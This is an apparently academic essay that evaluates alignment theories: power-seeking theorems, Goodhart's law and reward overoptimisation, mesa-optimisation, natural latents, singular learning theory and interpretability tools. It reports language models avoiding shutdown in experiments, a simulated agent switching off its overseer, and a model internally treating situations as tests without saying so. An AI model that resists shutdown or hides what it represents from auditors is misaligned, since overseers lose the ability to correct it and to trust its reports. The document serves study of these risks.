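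The theorem by Turner and colleagues does not assume that rewards are random. Suppose the left end state is worth 3 and the two on the right are worth 2 and 1, so the agent goes left. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the states, and four of them put the 3 on the right. The theorem generalises this argument. If the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the side with more options as favour the other. Agents maximising their long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

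The result is not true by definition, because the action that leads to more power is sometimes the wrong one for most goals. Suppose one road leads to a place where the agent can stay or continue to either of two others, and a second road leads straight to those two. The first road leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is a detour unless its first stop is the best of the three places. The second road is therefore optimal two thirds of the time. Turner and colleagues gave an example with these numbers.

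### Whether the theorems apply to trained systems

Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems cover only optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is closer to what people fear.

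Richard Ngo had told Turner that optimal behaviour was the wrong thing to study. Ngo argued that an optimal human would be born with a vast store of knowledge, so studying one would not help predict what actual humans do. Turner answered that simplified models are a normal place to start. He later wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree", and that ignoring Ngo's point had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were informative about agents that plan towards internally represented goals.

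Optimality was the easier assumption to remove. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extended the results to many imperfect decision-makers. Roughly, the extended results require that changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. But in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner applies this to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". According to a footnote in a version of the 2019 paper, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, reward functions sometimes describe a trained agent's goals, as in chess, and sometimes do not.

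Philosophers have questioned other steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he has other values. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity and that they would not care enough about the harm, and the theorems establish neither.

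Thorstad's best objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the fork example, replacing the left end state with three independent ones would make going left optimal three times out of five.

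If that conclusion is right, designers can keep AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown. A defender of the theorem could count only the differences that matter to the agent's goals, but that requires some knowledge of those goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

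Thorstad also argues that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's goals reveal little about the agent itself. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this by noting that designers try to choose good reward functions. The theorems are therefore more useful as a warning about designers' mistakes than as a forecast. If a designer's errors scatter the rewards more or less at random, the resulting reward function will usually favour staying switched on.

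*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. Tarsney uses decision trees with arbitrary final goals instead of the states and discounted rewards of reinforcement learning, and proves that, in several senses, power is useful for most goals. He also proves that many choices can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals, so instrumental convergence predicts nothing in those cases. The thesis is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Dmitri Gallow accepts that agents may tend to keep their options open but denies that this favours disempowering humans, since a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

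### What shutdown experiments confirm

In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, leading language models often avoided shutdown to finish a set of maths problems, which appears to support the theorems. So do the results of earlier questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

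These results refute the claim that machines will resist shutdown only if somebody programs them to, but they don't show why these models resisted. The 2026 paper, which tests a small model's choices between continuing and stopping, warns that a preference for continuing does not establish that the model has a goal of self-preservation. The large effect of wording in the Schlatter experiments also suggests that some models were weighing conflicting instructions. A better test of the theorems would vary how many options shutdown removes and check whether resistance changes as well.

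Incentives predict behaviour better when researchers know the system's exact rewards. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studied a small simulated "child" that earns rewards for itself and for caring for a "mother" who can interrupt it. A formula implies that the child should switch her off when the reward for care falls below about 82% of its own reward. When the child's own reward was high, some versions switched her off often in all five runs, while others almost never did. This supports ordinary reasoning about expected reward, which needs no general theorem about power.

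### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four ways this can happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a basketball team that chooses players by height, and the example extends to all four:

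- **Regressional:** height is only loosely related to ability, so the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.
- **Extremal:** the relationship changes at the extremes. The tallest people in the world often have medical conditions that make sport difficult.
- **Causal:** raising the measure does not raise what it stands for. Thick-soled shoes make players taller but no better.
- **Adversarial:** candidates who know the rule stuff their shoes before the measurement.

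The distinction is useful because these problems need different solutions. Suppose ability and measurement error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A candidate who scores 10 points above average can be expected to be only 5 points above average in ability. A coach who knows this can discount the scores, and a higher-scoring candidate is still the better choice. Discounting doesn't help if higher scores go with lower ability at the extremes.

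Developers of language models face this problem when they train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then optimise another model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this optimisation eventually makes answers worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised answers against those, and checked how the large model scored the results.

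They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the model that writes the answers. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by *d*, the square root of a quantity from information theory called the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true score, according to the large model, closely followed these curves:

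- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and for best-of-*n*, β falls smoothly as the reward model gets larger. Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, although the smaller reward model's score keeps rising.

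### Whether theory predicted the curves

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying different ones on the data, but they then made one real prediction. They settled on the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted up to *n* = 60,000, although this extension increases *d* only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the smaller reward models' own scores. The formula for reinforcement learning also has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right near that point.

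Theory anticipated the general shape. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied systems whose goals leave out some of the things people care about, and found very similar curves in toy environments. If errors are well behaved, the regressional effects described in the 2018 classification would by themselves make the true score keep rising with the measured one, so the observed fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues suggested that α reflects regressional effects and β mostly extremal ones. This interpretation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the curves.

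The two sizes of language model they tested reached their peaks at almost the same distance, although a larger model might be expected to exploit a flawed reward model faster. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the curves might not hold for systems capable of adversarial behaviour.

Later work has supported the formulas only loosely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these too, but a quadratic in *d*, the best-of-*n* form, fitted about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems more general than either formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference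 data, and still treats accurate laws as a goal.

Theorists have made more progress on why the fall happens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that it depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. For example, a glitch might give one answer in 10,000 an enormous random score, whatever its quality. The top scorer out of 100 answers will probably still be good, because there is only a 1% chance that the glitch affects any of them. Out of 100,000 answers, the top scorer will almost certainly be one the glitch affected, so on average it will be no better than an answer picked at random.

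El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising a proxy too much is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) developed the distinction without assuming that the proxy's error is independent of the true goal. Dropping that assumption matters in practice because the answers a reward model overrates most may also be unusually bad.

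### Mesa-optimisation and the need for mathematics

Training a neural network is a kind of optimisation, since it searches for settings that perform well. Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that the resulting network may also be an optimiser, which searches for ways to achieve its own objective. They called the training process the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's objective match the one it was supposed to learn.

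These definitions are in words, but they correct the mistaken assumption that a system trained to maximise a reward must have that reward as its goal. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Hubinger and colleagues had warned about this kind of failure, but the experiment did not establish that the agent was searching through possible plans, as a mesa-optimiser would.

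Thorstad doubts that such examples support predictions of catastrophe, because the agents were very simple and broader training should make their mistakes less likely. He also reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. That is weak evidence, since a model's answer about a hypothetical case may not match its behaviour in a real one.

The same distinction exposes a gap in the power-seeking theorems. Turner and colleagues' proofs assume that the agent optimises the reward function, so they could not reveal that a trained agent might have learned a different goal. In this case, an informal distinction did more to remove a confusion than an exact theory of a related subject.

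Deconfusion doesn't always need mathematics. Words are enough to separate two things that people had been treating as one, such as the goal of training and the goal of the trained system. They are less useful when the answer depends on quantities. Few people would guess without calculating that a robot should defer at an error rate of 39% but not 41%, or that more selection can make the chosen answer worse even if the errors are independent of quality. Informal terms are also harder to apply to unclear cases. The definition of a mesa-optimiser, for example, doesn't include a test for whether a particular language model is one.

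### Scores on the five tests

| | Reuse | Problem dissolution | Predictive payoff | Convergence | Limit result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-switch game | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Power-seeking theorems | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Goodhart's law | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Mesa-optimisation | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |

The off-switch game partly passes the test of limit results because it shows that a robot certain of its objective has no reason to defer to a fallible human. This result rules out one design, but Carey's hard-coded rule and Thornley's incomplete preferences avoid it by changing the assumptions. The power-seeking theorems partly pass the test of problem dissolution because they show that a system can tend to avoid shutdown without any humanlike instinct. They don't settle the original dispute, because it was about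 the systems people will actually build.

Goodhart's law passes on reuse because Gao and colleagues used the four categories to interpret their experiments, and other researchers then fitted their curves to new training methods. However, *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) cites the categories without using them; it summarises them as earlier work and then presents its own case studies. Goodhart's law fails on convergence because its mathematical versions start from different causes, such as missing features or rare large errors, and have not led to a single definition. Mesa-optimisation gets partial credit for prediction. The paper appeared three years before the agent that collected keys, but it gave no way to calculate when such a failure would occur.

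## Natural latents and singular learning theory, 2020–2026

Researchers need a way to describe what a trained network has learned in order to find out whether it has a goal of its own and what that goal is about. Two mathematical theories offer parts of such a description. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which began around 2020, led to a definition of the concepts that different minds should share. People have so far judged it mainly by its theorems. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, assigns a number to each state a network passes through in training, and researchers have estimated that number for real networks.

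### Two conditions on a concept

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will develop similar concepts in the same environment. If so, an AI system probably has something close to the human concept of a tree or a person, and its designers could refer to that concept when they specify a goal. But testing the hypothesis requires specifying which concepts it covers.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a definition. A latent is an unobserved variable that helps to explain observed ones. It is natural over the parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

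- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, the parts are independent, so one part gives no further information about another.
- Redundancy: each part on its own reveals the latent.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container roughly meets both conditions. Any small region of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in a distant region.

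For two parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ and a latent Λ, mediation means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have zero mutual information given Λ. Redundancy means that Λ has zero entropy given either part alone. Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow each a small error, measured in bits.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, its bias, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The parts are two runs of 1,000 flips each. The bias meets the first condition exactly but the second only approximately, since 1,000 flips reveal it only to within about three percentage points.

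People who see different runs can more easily agree on which side came up more often. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that someone who has seen one run has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. But the majority fails the first condition badly. The two runs share about 3.9 bits of information, and they still share about 2.9 bits once the majority is known, because 900 heads in one run suggests about 900 in the other.

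A compromise is to divide the possible biases into ten equal bands and record the band that the first run points to. Given the band, the runs share only about 1 more bit of information, but the second run leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the band. Narrower bands would reduce the first error but increase the second, so the coin has only approximate natural latents.

The second condition has a precedent in the common information of Shannon's lattice theory, which a little noise can reduce to zero. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by allowing for error. If one person gets a playing card's colour wrong 1% of the time, the colour is still an approximate natural latent, with an error of about 0.08 bits.

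### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

The main theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had pointed out that theories with identical predictions can have entirely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell assumed that each latent fully explains how the two parts are related, and asked when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

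In the proof, each part reveals some quantity *R*, and the two parts are independent given Bob's latent. *R* as read from the first part is then independent of *R* as read from the second. Since these are the same quantity, *R* is independent of itself given Bob's latent, so it cannot vary once the latent is known. Bob's latent therefore determines *R*, or nearly determines it if there are small errors. In the coin example, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about a run's majority, and the true figure is about 0.04 bits.

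So Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. Bob could use the whole first part as his latent, since anyone who knows the first part can learn nothing more about it from the second. Alice's latent must then be a function of the first part alone. Bob could also use the second part, so her latent must be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This partly dissolves Quine's puzzle by identifying cases where people who make identical predictions must share a concept. It also means that two people who have each found a natural latent over the same parts have reason to expect that they found the same one.

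The guarantee is only that a translation exists. If Bob stored his concepts in encrypted form, a function from his concepts to Alice's would still exist, but she might have no practical way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The guarantee also requires the two agents to divide the world into the same parts, and many divisions have no useful natural latent.

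### The 2023 critique and a conjecture that needed two proofs

In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023) reviewed Wentworth's earlier work and wrote out formal proofs of results he had only sketched. One was the Telephone Theorem, under which information passed along a very long chain either survives perfectly or disappears. They objected that several central claims still lacked theoretical support, and that the results left out how a mind would encode its abstractions. They also worried that more than three years of work had produced no major experimental test.

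Wentworth agreed with much of the complaint about theory and admitted he had been overexcited. He had assumed that the information that survives over long distances could usually be summarised in a few numbers, as in physics, and now thought this was arguably false in general. The definition of natural latents, published later in 2023, filled one gap by allowing for approximation, but did not provide the missing experiments.

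Wentworth and Lorell also had a looser version of the redundancy condition, which requires only that someone who has seen one part learns little more about the latent from the other. The coin's bias has a total error of about 1 bit under this version (half a bit for each run), and the ten bands have a total error of about 1.4 bits under the stricter one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a latent meets the looser conditions with a small error, another latent meets the strict ones with an error no larger than a fixed multiple of the first.

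They offered $500 for a proof in April 2025 and published their own four months later, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". Then Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that one step was wrong. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) described counterexamples in which the error from that step was unbounded, along with numerical evidence that the conjecture itself was true. It also suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

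That took seven months. In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof, obtained with language models and checked by computer, that put the multiple at 1,771. Other people, also working with AI systems, soon lowered it to 96 and proved that it could not be less than about 1.95. A multiple of 96 settles the conjecture but gives a weak guarantee, since a total error of 0.01 bits under the looser conditions could become 0.96 bits under the strict ones. The translation theorem does not depend on the conjecture, so the failed proof did not affect it.

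### Who has used natural latents

Outsiders have mostly worked on the theory itself. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof of the step that the translation theorem relies on. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* restates the definition in a form that may be easier to compute. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports some smaller results obtained with Gillen.

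In a review attached to *Natural Latents The Math*, one reader applied the idea to everyday conversation. The reader suggested that someone discussing how society will respond to AI should not dwell on yesterday's chat with ChatGPT, because one conversation reveals too little about the larger variable. This example borrows the formalism's words but doesn't need its theorems. The reader admitted that simpler graphs would probably have taught the same lesson, and had not "got that much value out of it so far".

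Attempts to find natural latents in real networks have also produced little. One early experiment compared images produced by networks trained on the same data and matched some features between them, but it revealed hardly anything about the networks' internals. Wentworth and Lorell cite other people's evidence that separately trained networks develop similar representations. That evidence supports the broad hypothesis that minds converge, but networks could converge on concepts that are not natural latents.

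For a sharper test, researchers could first look in the data for a variable that meets both conditions, for example in the two halves of a set of photographs. They could then predict that separately trained networks will represent it more consistently than other equally useful variables. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell planned what would be a first step, a search of datasets for groups of three variables in which each makes the other two independent.

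### How many parameters matter

Singular learning theory starts from a different puzzle. Statisticians normally expect a curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, than data points to match the data but predict badly. Neural networks often have far more parameters than they need to memorise their training data, yet they usually predict new cases well.

Watanabe studied Bayesian learning, in which every setting of the parameters keeps a weight that depends on how well it explains the data. Suppose that there are *n* training examples, and that *L* is the lowest loss (average error) in some region of settings. The free energy *F* of that region measures how little of the total weight it receives. For large *n*, Watanabe proved that

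*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

leaving out smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy dominates. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set.

A model with one parameter, *w*, shows where λ comes from. After *n* examples, the data have mostly ruled out values of *w* whose loss is more than about 1/*n* above the minimum. If the loss is *w*², the remaining values satisfy *w*² < 1/*n* and form an interval of width 2*n*^(−1/2). If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2*n*^(−1/4). When *w* can range from −1 to 1 and *n* is 10,000, 1% of values remain in the first case and 10% in the second. The logarithm of the remaining fraction is −½ log *n* in the first case and −¼ log *n* in the second. This logarithm enters the free energy with the opposite sign, so λ, the coefficient of log *n*, is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴.

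If a model has *d* parameters and all of them matter in the first way, λ is *d*/2, and the formula matches a standard statistical penalty for complexity. But if a network ignores a neuron's output, that neuron's input weights make no difference. Redundancies like this can make λ much smaller than *d*/2. The mistake in the original puzzle was to treat the number of parameters as the measure of complexity.

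The formula also implies that learning can proceed in jumps. Suppose one region has λ = 5 and another has λ = 10 but a loss 0.01 lower. With 1,000 examples, the second region's better fit counts for 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 in its favor, and its extra complexity counts for 5 × log 1,000, or about 35, against it, so the simpler region dominates. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 46, so the more accurate region dominates. The switch happens at around 4,200 examples.

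### Measuring λ during training

Alignment researchers took up the theory around 2023. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, announced two weeks of tutorials and research talks in Berkeley that June. The same year, Edmund Lau and colleagues published a practical way to estimate λ near a network's current settings. A program takes many small random steps from those settings, favouring low loss and staying close to the start. The estimate is

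(*n* / log *n*) × (average loss along the walk − loss at the start).

For the losses *w*² and *w*⁴, an ideal walk gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4. Lau and colleagues also tested the method on networks without the usual nonlinear steps, for which mathematicians can calculate λ exactly. The estimates agreed well with the theory for networks of up to 100 million parameters.

Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues applied the method throughout training in 2024. They trained one of their networks, a language model with about 3 million parameters, for 50,000 steps. The estimate of λ repeatedly rose and levelled off, and they used its turning points to divide training into five stages. They then separately tested what the model could do. By about step 900 it had learned which words tend to follow which, and the estimate had risen by about 26. By step 6,500 it had learned longer common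 phrases, and the estimate had risen by about another 22. Over the next 10,000 steps the model developed a mechanism for continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text, while the estimate fell by about 2 and then rose by about 9.

Their second network learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Late in training, the estimate fell by about 44 in one stage while the loss hardly changed. The network was apparently becoming simpler, which someone watching only the loss would have missed. Liam Carroll, one of the researchers, stressed that the method can find such stages without prior knowledge of the model or the data.

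This is good evidence that λ tracks something real, because behavioural tests confirmed stages that the researchers had found in another way. It is weaker evidence of the theory's predictive power, because the theory did not predict when the stages would come or what the network would learn in each. The estimate of λ also depends on the settings of the random walk. If every parameter of the language model mattered, λ would be about 1.5 million. The estimates are in the tens partly because of real redundancy in the parameters and partly because the walk explores only some of the neighbourhood, so changes during training are more informative than the absolute numbers.

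### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize well. What a learning system tends to learn depends on which functions its parameters produce and on how likely each parameter setting was before training. Watanabe's main theorem assumes very little about either, so Skalse argued that it can't explain why neural networks generalize better than other overparameterized systems.

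His example was a system with 15 parameters that computes

*f*(*x*) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃*x* + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x*³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅*x*⁴.

Given the single data point (1, 1), the simplest answer is *f*(*x*) = 1. Skalse said that *x*⁴ has the lowest λ, because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged, and that the system would therefore prefer the more complicated function.

This example does not seem to work. To compute the constant 1, θ₁ must be 1 and each of the four products must contain a zero, which leaves ten parameters free. To compute *x*⁴, θ₁ must be 0, three of the products must contain a zero, and the last five parameters must multiply to 1. That also leaves ten degrees of freedom, and λ is the same for both functions. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ.

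But Murfet accepted that other examples would make the point. For instance, a designer could build a system whose loss behaves like *w*² near a simple function and like *w*⁴ near a complicated one. The system would favour the complicated function, and Watanabe's theorem would still hold.

Murfet's answer was to separate two questions. One is how a system with too many parameters can predict well at all, and he thought the theory came close to answering that. The other is why neural networks in particular do so on real data, which he agreed it did not explain. He did think it had made the second question more precise. In Watanabe's theory, the expected error on new data is roughly

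*L*₀ + (λ + ν)/*n*,

where *L*₀ is the best achievable loss and ν is a second measure of how the model responds to data. The question is then why *L*₀, λ and ν are small for neural networks.

Murfet also conceded that some people at the Berkeley meeting had thought the second question was already answered, and that Skalse's criticism of how enthusiasts presented the theory was fair. Skalse conceded that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. They agreed that the theory was more promising for explaining sudden changes during training.

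Skalse's own explanation is that random settings of a neural network are far more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that training resembles picking at random among the settings that fit the data. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, granted that this was closer to how people use deep learning, but thought it could also count as part of singular learning theory. That seems a reasonable use of the name, but it doesn't show that Watanabe's theorem contributes to the explanation.

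Murfet had given up this claim, but FAR.AI repeated it in its summary of a 2025 talk by Hoogland, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, writing that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize". Shannon had complained of similar overstatement in 1956.

### Finite data and the work since

Dmitry Vaintrob raised another problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Watanabe's formula is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and with finite data its errors could be enormous for networks with many parameters. Suppose the loss is *w*⁴ + 0.01*w*². The second term is larger very close to zero, so the exact λ is 1/2. But with fewer than about 10,000 examples, most of the surviving settings are far enough from zero for the first term to dominate, and the system behaves as if λ were closer to 1/4. Researchers' estimates of λ for real networks may therefore describe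 those networks better than the exact λ in the theorem.

Later experiments have moved closer to prediction. In 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues compressed language models from the Pythia family, for instance by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Models with higher estimates of λ were harder to compress, and in some cases the relationship was nearly linear. The theory gives a reason to expect this, because λ measures how precisely the parameters must be set.

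In January 2026 George Wang and Daniel Murfet reported using the theory to choose training data. They sped up or delayed the formation of a known circuit in a small language model by giving some examples more weight. They also trained networks to check whether brackets were balanced. Several algorithms can solve this task perfectly on the training data, and Wang and Murfet used differences in λ to influence which one the network learned. This is a better test than dividing a finished training run into stages, because the intervention could have failed. The method has yet to work on anything like a leading model.

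On the five tests, the two theories come out quite differently:

| | Reuse | Problem dissolution | Predictive payoff | Convergence | Limit result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural latents | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Singular learning theory | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

Natural latents pass the convergence test because requiring guaranteed translation leads to exactly one definition. Shannon's lattice theory also did best on that test but failed the reuse test, which is a reason for caution, although natural latents are much more robust to noise. Singular learning theory passes the reuse test because Watanabe developed it to compare statistical models, and others have used his theorem to study how networks develop.

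### Finite factored sets and infra-Bayesianism

Two other formalisms have attracted interest within alignment, but few people besides their inventors have obtained results with them.

Scott Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as an alternative to Pearl's causal graphs. The theory describes each possible world as a combination of independent factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and *X* comes before *Y* if *X*'s history is part of *Y*'s. For example, let *X* and *Y* be two yes-or-no variables, and let *D* record whether they differ. Suppose *X* is independent of *D*, and not by coincidence, so their histories share no factors. *Y* and *D* together determine *X*, so every factor in *X*'s history must be in *Y*'s history or *D*'s. None are in *D*'s, so they are all in *Y*'s, and *X* comes before *Y*. A causal graph containing only *X*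 and *Y* could not show which comes first.

This is an elegant result, but the theory has seen little reuse. Alex Appel extended it to infinitely many factors in 2021. *Factored Space Models* (2024) took it further, but Garrabrant was one of the paper's six authors. Appel's extension is therefore the only clear result without Garrabrant, and it enlarges the theory instead of using it to solve someone else's problem.

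Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Suppose that an agent knows every even-numbered coin flip will be heads but has no idea what produces the others. An ordinary Bayesian must still assign probabilities to the odd-numbered flips. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which here contains every distribution in which the even-numbered flips are heads. The agent picks the action whose average result is best under the worst distribution in the set for that action. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had derived a very similar rule from axioms about preferences in 1989, which counts in favour of the basic idea.

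The clearest outside application is Gergely Szücs's 2024 interpretation of quantum mechanics, which uses an extension of the theory. However, Kosoy contributed several of the interpretation's main ideas. David Matolcsi, who had studied the theory closely, published a mostly critical review in 2023. Both formalisms are still young by the standards of Nash's equilibrium, so their lack of users is only mild evidence against them.

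### Tools without a full account

People who study trained networks directly have had more success developing tools than explaining networks completely. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving manageable.

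The need had also become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. People who read only a model's output may therefore miss what it is doing. Anthropic already uses text-translation tools in some of its monitors, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool that puts a language model's internal activity into words. A second model writes a description of the activity, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

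The tool does not rely on any definition of a concept, and so far it has been much more useful for auditing than natural latents have. But its training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the researchers had to check their findings with other methods. With a good theory of concepts, they might be able to tell when a description is trustworthy. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares the situation to the steam engine, which people built and used before they had the science to prevent disasters. On that comparison, it is normal for usable tools to come before the theory.

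Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from reverse-engineering whole networks a year before Anthropic did, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Not everyone agrees that full explanations are so far off. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He reports that in an image model with a few ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If language models are similar, checking whether the variables inside a network are natural latents should become much easier.

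## What a proof shows when AI systems can write it

Language models found a proof of the conjecture about natural latents, which helped the theory. The proof also makes the next theorem about a new formalism harder to interpret, because readers used to be able to infer something from a theorem about the work behind it.

Before AI systems could write proofs, a person who proved a hard theorem about a new definition had usually spent months working with it and trying examples. If the definition let in something absurd, they had a good chance of noticing and giving up. Suppose that one new definition in ten captures its concept, and that people finish hard theorems about half of the good definitions but only 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 definitions, about 5 good ones and 4.5 bad ones will have theorems, so a theorem raises the chance that a definition is good from 10% to about 53%. If an AI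 system can prove a hard theorem about almost any definition, the chance stays close to 10%.

### How cheap theorems have become

In early December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI systems are not just good at searching for counterexamples.

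The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This took about 41 days, according to Hutchison (2026) in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*. OpenAI said that finding solutions to ten other open problems cost roughly $2,000 in total, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, nobody had made progress on the main question in any of the ten for at least a decade.

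Checking proofs has become easier too. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. One contributor to the Lean forum thought it would be hopeless to get humans to write the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long.

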